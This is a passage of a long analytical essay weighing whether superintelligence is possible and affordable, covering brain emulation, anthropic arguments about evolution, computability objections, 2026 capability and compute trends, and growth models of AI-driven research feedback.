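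Critics have disputed that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) surveys a symposium on Chalmers's paper in which the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is not computational, the AI researcher Francis Heylighen argued that it is inseparable from its environment, and the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky argued that no simulation can match microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. In a later reply, Chalmers says that an AI can have a robot body, or that engineers can simulate the environment along with the brain, though this would take more resources. As for complexity, he expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants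 estimates", but they could be badly wrong without affecting the premise, since it allows centuries.

A critic could also argue that something non-physical steers the brain and can't be copied. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, but he doesn't think the matter is entirely settled.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument for human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster.

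But evolution may have produced human-level intelligence only by extreme luck. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two hypotheses. On one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which evolves on most planets with life. On the other, workable designs are so rare that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under both hypotheses, every evolved civilization will find that evolution produced it. Since this observation is certain either way, it seems to give someone who starts at 50 percent for each hypothesis no reason to change that estimate.

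Whether this objection succeeds depends on an unresolved dispute about how people should reason from their own existence. According to the self-indication assumption, people should treat their existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers like them. That favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh practically any biological evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the same assumption can also make people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, if they initially give that any positive credence. The self-sampling assumption has people reason as though they were a random member of some class of observers. If that class contains only human-level minds, their existence doesn't favour either hypothesis, and they need other evidence.

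Some of that evidence comes from animals outside the human line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently. The selection effect doesn't guarantee that people would find such animals, so these cases count against the idea that complex learning is nearly impossible to evolve.

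Octopuses and crows are evidence against only some of the ways intelligence might be hard to evolve. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is extremely hard, with 10 percent for a barrier at complex learning and tool use and 30 percent for barriers elsewhere. If octopuses and crows rule out the first barrier, the chance falls only to 30/90, or about 33 percent. The lucky step could have come earlier, in the neurons that all these animals inherited, or later, since no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is consistent with human-level intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but that evolution should still make us more confident that AI is feasible.

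If evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky, engineers could in principle imitate it on computers, but at a huge cost. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive in the world's animals at any one time, and assume a billion years of evolution. With a simple model that uses 1,000 operations to simulate one neuron for one second, replaying all of this in a year would take

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

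Simulating the evolution of intelligence would take about 10³⁷ operations per second under one model of the neuron, and between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ under others. The fastest supercomputer at the time of the estimate managed 10¹⁶. If computers kept getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, as they recently had, they would still be too slow for the 10³⁷ estimate by a factor of about a million after a century. Engineers could do much better than evolution, because most of what evolution selected for was unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The method therefore seems possible in principle, but the savings alone leave the computing it needs uncertain by a factor of 10²⁰.

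Selection effects don't cast doubt on whether human-level intelligence is physically possible, because brains exist, however lucky their origin was. They don't weaken the emulation argument either, since engineers can study a working brain without repeating its evolution. Chalmers now relies mainly on the emulation argument and treats the evolutionary one as secondary.

### From human-level to more than human

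The argument for the next step, from AI to AI+, is that people will produce human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers observes, improving how people conceive doesn't make their children more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary programming and artificial evolution are probably extendible too.

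Emulation is the best argument for the previous step, human-level AI, but it is not clearly extendible, since past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter. Chalmers replies that emulations would help people find an extendible method. They could run on faster hardware, or researchers could modify them and learn from the results. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, but this step doesn't require unlimited extension, because a small improvement on the most intelligent human is enough for AI+.

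It would be a remarkable coincidence if superintelligence were infeasible because humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or because human ability to create intelligence runs out exactly at the human level. It would be especially odd for evolution to have reached the best possible design, since it had to trade intelligence against energy use and the size of a baby's head.

### Objections from the limits of computation

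Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human can see that this statement is true while a machine following the rules cannot prove it, so no machine can equal a human mind. A common reply is that the human can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, which may be impossible for a system as complicated as a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose also holds that the brain is not algorithmic and attributes this to unusual quantum processes.

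Chalmers points out that superintelligence doesn't have to be a conventional computer. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, so if the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers could try to build a device that uses them too. Such a device would probably be much harder to make than a faster computer, so Penrose's view, if correct, would reduce the chance that superintelligence is affordable or near more than it would reduce the chance that it is possible.

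The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules. This was a serious criticism of programs built from such rules, but his view is compatible with the brain working by lower-level processes like those in neural networks, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

Selmer Bringsjord, another participant in the symposium, argues from the theory of computation that AI on ordinary computers can never lead to AI++. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and theorists have described machines that could do more. He says Turing-level machines can never create these more powerful ones. He also places humans in the more powerful class, which would rule out even human-level AI.

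The claim that superintelligence requires a higher class of machine rests on a confusion between computational class and intelligence. If human brains are Turing-level, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to one class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the highest intelligence possible in that class. If machines above the Turing level are physically possible, a Turing-level AI with robot arms might assemble one from natural materials, because the limits of that level apply only to its own calculations and digital inputs and outputs. Chalmers sees little reason to place humans above the Turing level. If they are above it, some natural process puts them there, and engineers might be able to use that process too.

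### Objections from complexity

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They hold that engineering it requires emulating the human neurocognitive system in software, which in turn requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. But the brain, they say, is a complex system, so its behaviour depends on more than the last few steps of its history, and averaging over time or space loses information. They conclude that no model can predict the brain's behaviour well enough for anyone to build the emulation.

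Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that this shows at most that the task is impractical with current techniques. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but they don't prove that no other type could exist. They also ask for too much accuracy. Human drivers misjudge things and have accidents, so a machine could match them without predicting traffic perfectly. Rapaport adds that the specialists Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems call such systems algorithmic and think that people *can* understand them.

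The premise that engineers have to emulate the brain is weaker still. Most AI researchers want a system that can do what a person does, by whatever means. Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and argue that there is no adequate source of data for training a machine to master it. Language models have since learned to write fluently from large collections of text, and nobody needed a predictive model of the brain to train them. Landgrebe and Smith's *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* responds that these models don't understand what they write and merely compute the most likely output. But a lack of understanding doesn't rule out superintelligence if intelligence is measured by behaviour, as it is for Chalmers.

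A more technical objection comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They set out to prove that learning to behave like a human from data is intractable, meaning that the computation it needs grows unmanageably as the problem gets larger. They imagine an engineer who can draw examples of situations paired with what people do in them. The engineer has to find a program *A*, below some maximum length, that responds to situations appropriately more often than chance:

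Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε.

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours appropriate in situation *s*, and ε is a margin that can shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time. ScienceBlog quotes Olivia Guest, a co-author of the paper, as saying that even with perfect data "there is no conceivable method of achieving what big tech companies promise."

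The proof connects learning human behaviour to a problem known to be intractable. Given strings of bits with yes-or-no labels, either a short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to tell which. According to the proof, a method that could always learn human behaviour could also learn from these strings, and checking whether the program it returned does better than a coin toss would then solve the problem. So if that problem is intractable, learning human behaviour must be too.

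Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that works on any data a computer can efficiently generate. Human behaviour is highly structured; chess players, for instance, make legal moves. A method might exploit this structure and still fail on arbitrary strings. It would then not solve the intractable problem, so there would be no contradiction. The proof shows only that *some* data are too hard to learn from, which computer scientists already knew.

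Guerzhoy shows that the proof fails by replacing "human behaviour" with "image recognition". The same reasoning then implies that no one can feasibly train a computer to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though researchers did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for methods suited to its structure. Guerzhoy claims only to have refuted this proof that human-level AI is impossible, not to have proved that it is possible.

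Superintelligence is feasible if even one approach to building it can work, and each of these objections would rule out some approaches at most. The proof, even if repaired, would cover only learning from examples of human behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith's objection would rule out emulating the brain, and Penrose's would rule out conventional computers.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. When AI Impacts set out its seven steps in 2022, the evidence it cited from existing systems was their ability to recognize images and write human-like language. That evidence is now much stronger. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the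 generalized hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It also cites formally verified progress, again made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

These results confirm that unaided human brains are not at the limit of what is possible in mathematics. They don't refute the argument from Gödel's theorem, which is about statements that a given set of rules can never prove. But conventional computers have now contributed to some of the hardest proofs in mathematics, the field where one would most expect a special non-computational insight to be indispensable.

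Kelly and colleagues' main purpose is to measure how the same kind of system fails at easy things. Their test has 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on each of four tries, and some of the other models did far worse.

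If a model had an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right, it would get all sixteen right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular families. Of the wrong answers, 73 percent were on visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

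Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail at ordinary tasks. They do show that a system can be superhuman in one field and unreliable in another that people find trivial. This is probably not a permanent barrier. Animals with far smaller brains than ours see well, and the best models could solve every family of questions when only one of four tries had to succeed. But extra reasoning helped only a little, which suggests that better vision will take more than longer thinking.

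Such uneven abilities make it hard to say how close these systems are to human level. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if you can weight tasks however you like, a system's lowest possible average score is its score on its worst task. A system that scores 0.98 on ninety-nine tasks and 0.2 on the hundredth can have an average anywhere from 0.2 to 0.98, depending on the weights. Whether the systems of late 2026 are at "human level" therefore depends on how much weight is given to tasks they do well, such as mathematics, and to tasks they do badly, such as counting mugs.

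Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves less room to choose which abilities count, because it covers practically every field. Mathematics is unusually favourable because a computer can check proofs and discard the ones that fail. No such check exists for political judgement or for choosing which scientific question to pursue. Chalmers warns that a measure of intelligence may correlate strongly with the ability to calculate but only weakly with wisdom, and that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

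The evidence makes it very hard to doubt that superintelligence is physically possible. Brains show that general intelligence can exist, and the proofs show that, in at least one demanding field, machines can help produce results that people had not managed alone. The evidence also strongly suggests that people can build systems of this kind, since they have already done so for mathematics and programming with a method that is extendible in Chalmers's sense. It is still unclear whether that method will work in fields where answers are hard to check, but if it doesn't, emulation and other routes remain.

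Affordability is the least certain of the four claims. Companies could evidently pay for existing systems, but we can't infer from this what a superintelligence would cost, and the estimates for replaying evolution show how large the uncertainty can be. AI Impacts expects the economic value of superhuman AI to be at least on the scale of the global labour market. If so, even a price of several trillion dollars might not deter buyers, but if the price were a thousand times higher, they would have to wait for cheaper methods or a much richer world.

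## Will the trends that drive AI progress last?

A superintelligence that nobody could pay for today may become affordable if computers keep getting cheaper and AI methods keep improving. That depends on whether current trends persist, which can mean any of these:

- Effort continues: people keep doing research and development, at whatever speed.
- The rate holds: whatever has been doubling every year goes on doubling every year.
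- The rate rises: each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The rate here is a percentage, so something that doubles every year grows at a constant rate, even though the absolute increase is larger each year. People who call progress "accelerating" sometimes mean only that the absolute increases are getting larger.

Suppose a goal is ten doublings away, which is about a thousandfold improvement, and the next doubling will take a year. If every doubling takes a year, the goal is ten years away. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the goal is six and a half years away, and if each takes 10 percent more, it is sixteen years away. If each takes twice as long as the last, it is 1,023 years away. In all four cases, effort continues and civilization eventually reaches the goal.

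Bostrom's long-run argument requires only that effort continue until it adds up to enough, because the Technological Completion Conjecture has no condition about speed. A shrinking population is a problem for the argument because total effort might then fall short. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in the 2030s also requires the rate of progress to hold, or at least not fall far, and some forecasts of an earlier date require it to rise.

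### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the best-known case that technological trends will continue. According to Bostrom, Kurzweil plots progress in computing, communications and biotechnology and finds exponential growth in each, typically with a doubling time of a couple of years. Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. He extends these trends and expects a singularity around 2045. It would be more gradual than Vinge's because it would come from a steady acceleration of technology in general rather than from machines that improve themselves very rapidly.

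Bostrom reports three criticisms. The simplest is that the trends may not last for the four decades that the forecast requires.

Another objection is that Kurzweil picked fast-growing technologies and left out slow ones. Economic growth might be a fairer index, because it counts every gain in productivity in proportion to its economic value, and the world economy takes about 20 years to double. Between 2007, when Bostrom was writing, and 2045, something that doubles every two years grows about 500,000-fold, while something that doubles every 20 years grows less than fourfold. But overall economic growth can look normal even when one technology is about to dominate the economy. If 1 percent of the economy doubled every two years and the rest every 20, the fast part would make up half of the total in about 15 years, yet overall growth would look fairly normal for the first few.

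The last criticism is that progress doesn't seem to have been exponential historically, since the historian Vaclav Smil holds that the most innovative decade was the 1880s. This conflicts with Kurzweil's exponential trend if we measure progress in absolute terms, because the 1880s should then look almost stagnant beside the present. But if we count doublings, a steady exponential makes every decade equally innovative, and Smil's ranking is evidence only against the idea that the rate of doubling has risen.

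A forecast about AI depends less on the choice of index than on whether the trends behind AI can continue, which varies by input.

### Training compute and algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that training compute was growing about fivefold a year, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

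The best models may depend less on this growth than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the very largest models could still have used more, because the disclosure was only about most models. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research.

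Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using better ones, or training for longer, so it is limited only by chips, power, money and how long developers are willing to wait.

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute. To measure it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then described a model's capability C by the formula

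C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models that Meta had trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute that a given capability requires therefore fell each year by a factor of

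exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This estimate could be far off. It rests on three families of four models each, and the plausible range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain every year.

Nobody knows the minimum compute needed to train a model as capable as today's. But sixfold savings a year can't continue for long. After twenty years, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁰, which a processor doing two billion operations a second could complete in 14 seconds. It is hard to believe that so little training could teach a model mathematics and programming at today's level, so the savings at this level of capability will probably run out within two decades. Developers might still find new savings at higher levels.

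### Chips, power and data

The research group Epoch AI tracks how much computing capacity new AI chips add worldwide each quarter. These additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a surge. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to that pace too.

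Counting operations understates what newer hardware can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Companies plan the largest data centres years ahead, so their plans show where growth is heading. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and in May 2026 it equalled that of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta plans a site nearly five times as large for the start of 2028, which would mean a doubling about every eight months, only slightly slower growth.

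The record for electrical power at one site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as the state of New York. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI now uses 30 gigawatts and its use doubled every year, it would need the whole supply in about seven years. Physics allows computers far better than today's, as Vinding's figures show, but the power grid will limit growth long before physics does.

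The supply of human-written text for training models is also limited. In the Stanford figures, the datasets for large language models double every eight months. At that pace, they would grow more than 30,000-fold in ten years, and people have surely not written 30,000 times as much usable text as the models have already read. Growth in human-written data must therefore slow sharply within a decade. Developers can also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, and computers can generate these in practically unlimited numbers. It is less clear whether training on such problems can improve skills that a computer can't check.

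### Money, and a trend that has to end

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year.

Growth like this has to end, as a calculation for four larger companies shows. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans for 2026 that Fortune reported in October add up to as much as $740 billion. The growth factor is 740 / 410, or about 1.805, and if it stayed the same,

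spending *n* years after 2026 = $740 billion × 1.805ⁿ.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose it grows by 5 percent a year in money terms.

| Year | Spending by the four companies | World output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | $120 trillion |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | $146 trillion |
| 2032 | $26 trillion | $161 trillion |
| 2034 | $83 trillion | $177 trillion |
| 2036 | $271 trillion | $195 trillion |

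By 2036, four companies would be spending more than the whole world produces. If world output did not grow, this would happen in 2035, so the result hardly depends on the assumed growth rate.

This gives a date by which the trend must have ended, and it will probably end much earlier. The four would pass a tenth of world output in 2032, and even that is an implausible amount for a few companies to invest. They may already be close to a tighter limit, since Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by these four and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, their spending can outgrow their earnings only if they use up savings or raise money from lenders and investors. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic nonetheless suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. US investment in computing infrastructure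 was 1.4 percent of the country's output in early 2026, twice its earlier share, so that share could double a few more times but not ten.

### The length of tasks that AI can do

Forecasters also extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate, such as 80 percent. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

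The horizon used to double about every seven months, but METR's researchers found signs that this had shortened to about four months in 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) incorporates METR's revised measurements and several new models. In it, Kokotajlo estimated a current doubling time of 4 months and Lifland 4.5, down from their earlier median of 5.5. In three years, the horizon grows 512-fold if it doubles every 4 months, about 93-fold at 5.5 months and about 35-fold at 7.

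Kokotajlo and colleagues call this trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming. A few months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon a system would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and possibly no finite horizon would be enough. In the spring Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the necessary horizon from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the expected date about six months earlier. People also disagree strongly about whether the doubling time will shorten, so their predictions differ enormously.

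Lifland and colleagues have therefore added two other measures: how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and those companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same three people chose the assumptions behind every method.

The horizon is also becoming harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are advancing fast while measurement gets more difficult. Measurement is likely harder in part because confirming a one-month horizon requires month-long tasks and skilled people willing to do them. Extrapolation can't make up for missing measurements. When Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon, they got 17 weeks, with a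 range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### Is the rate rising?

There is some evidence that AI progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found a break in their data in April 2024, after which the capability of the best models rose by 0.69 points a year instead of 0.35. Their method often detects accelerations that didn't happen (on average, it found one in 38 percent of simulations that had none), but METR's measurements point to a similar change in the same year. More recently, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

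The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that is still growing, that the data show one speed-up each at OpenAI and Anthropic, not a rate of progress that keeps rising. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and its models then took the lead. If Anthropic simply adopted the same kind of training later than OpenAI, its speed-up is not evidence that another will follow.

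Others expect the rate to keep rising. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress may quicken even without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The data so far fit both views. Choosing between them requires knowing how much AI research gains from using AI systems as researchers, which can't be determined from a trend line.

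### When one input stops growing

If the four companies' spending levelled off at $740 billion a year, they would still install new chips every year, and the same money would buy better ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how fast AI would improve if training compute stopped growing. The capability of the best models has been rising by about 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms alone would add about 0.3. Progress would therefore continue at a little over half its former pace, and an advance that now takes three years would take five and a half. Their range for algorithms alone is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the same advance could take anywhere from just over three years to more than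 sixteen.

Something similar may already have happened at OpenAI. In November 2026, the company published a measure of how well its models predict text, which they learn to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Yet OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, almost entirely through later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. Anyone watching only this measure would have thought that progress stopped in 2023. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the flat stretch is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little text, so the example is only suggestive.

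The inputs to AI progress depend on each other, so one can't always replace another. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, a method cuts the computation needed for training by 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations and by 75 percent at 10²⁵. If training runs stopped growing, developers would miss the extra gains these methods bring at larger scales, and algorithmic progress would slow too. The estimate of half the former pace may therefore be too high. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, but calls on them to publish the data that would show whether it is.

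Losing funding would do more damage than losing any other input, because money pays for chips, power, data and researchers. If investors lost confidence in AI, all of these could shrink together, and better algorithms could not make up the difference if nobody paid the people who find them. But AI research survived earlier periods when funding was scarce, and it would probably survive another. A collapse in investment could easily make a forecast for 2035 wrong, but it would threaten Bostrom's long-run argument only if research never recovered.

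## Would AI that does research speed progress up or meet diminishing returns?

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each improvement could speed up the next, and progress could become faster than it has been under human researchers. But improvements may become harder to find, and testing them may require experiments that greater intelligence can't speed up. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

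### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence depends on this feedback for its last step, from AI+ (more intelligent than any human) to AI++ (superintelligence). As in Good's argument, each generation of machines designs a better one until they reach superintelligence, unless something stops the process.

The step assumes that any gain in intelligence brings a matching percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th passes a hundred times the starting level. The thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But if a gain of 10 percent makes possible a further gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting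 level.

According to Chalmers, McDermott called the argument unsound in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) because a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replies that his argument rules out such a series by requiring every generation to gain at least some fixed amount. This answers the logical objection, but whether real systems would meet that requirement, as the proportionality thesis claims, is still disputed. McDermott also doubts that any method can be extended without limit, but Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods. They could also use what he calls "hill-leaping", spotting a promising kind of design far from the current one and jumping to it instead of improving by small steps.

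Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He observes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Returns can be high at the start of a field and fall later. The example is also about design ability rather than intelligence, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

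A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher" better than any existing teacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the limits of the brain would eventually hinder further improvement. AI designers have an advantage because they can change the learner as well as the lessons, but the parody still shows that being able to produce better improvers doesn't guarantee an explosion.

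If the thesis fails, speed might partly compensate. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. Even if each of its thoughts were no better than theirs, he would place it at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

### A model of the feedback

A simple growth model replaces "intelligence" with quantities that researchers can try to measure. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips. S doubles, for example, when the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers. Let R be all the research on AI software done so far. The model assumes that

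S = Rʳ,

so *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But the software is now twice as good and does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

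| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79 percent | 4.4 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 135 percent | 53 years |
| 0.3 | 504 percent | 2.6 million years |

When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. At 1.5, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in less than five years, so it must fail before then, but software could improve enormously first. When *r* is below 1, progress slows but never reaches a ceiling, unlike the series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent. At 0.7, software still becomes a thousand times better in about half a century. If that were enough for superintelligence, it would arguably satisfy Chalmers, who asks only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI+. At 0.3, the feedback is too weak to matter on any human timescale.

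Improvements become harder to find in every row of the table. Even at 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last. Evidence that research is getting harder therefore doesn't rule out an explosion unless the difficulty is growing faster than the researchers are improving.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. Thorstad called these assumptions implausible in the 2022 version of the paper and "undersupported" in the published version.

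One reason is that sustained exponential or faster growth over several orders of magnitude is extraordinary, so claims of it need extraordinary evidence. World population seemed to be growing hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and one famous model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Thorstad particularly criticizes a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom got this result by assuming that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter. He based that assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and wrongly took the effort behind it to be roughly constant.

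The objection is weaker against slower versions of the claim. Thorstad calculates that something that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty. This would be too slow for Bostrom's model, but it would fit within the decades that Chalmers allows. A posthuman future with no deadline doesn't require growth even that fast.

Another reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Thorstad cites, found that research productivity in chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry used vastly more labour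 and capital. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make.

The growth model allows for this, but the figures for chips are favourable to an explosion. Doubling every two years over those 43 years gives about 21 doublings in transistor count, while research effort had to rise about eighteenfold, or about four doublings. If cumulative research grew at the same rate as yearly research, *r* for chips was about 5, far above 1, even though Thorstad uses the field as a prime example of falling productivity. If a chip with twice as many transistors had been twice as good at designing chips, the industry's progress would have exploded. But chips did not design their successors, and no one would expect design ability to double with the transistor count.

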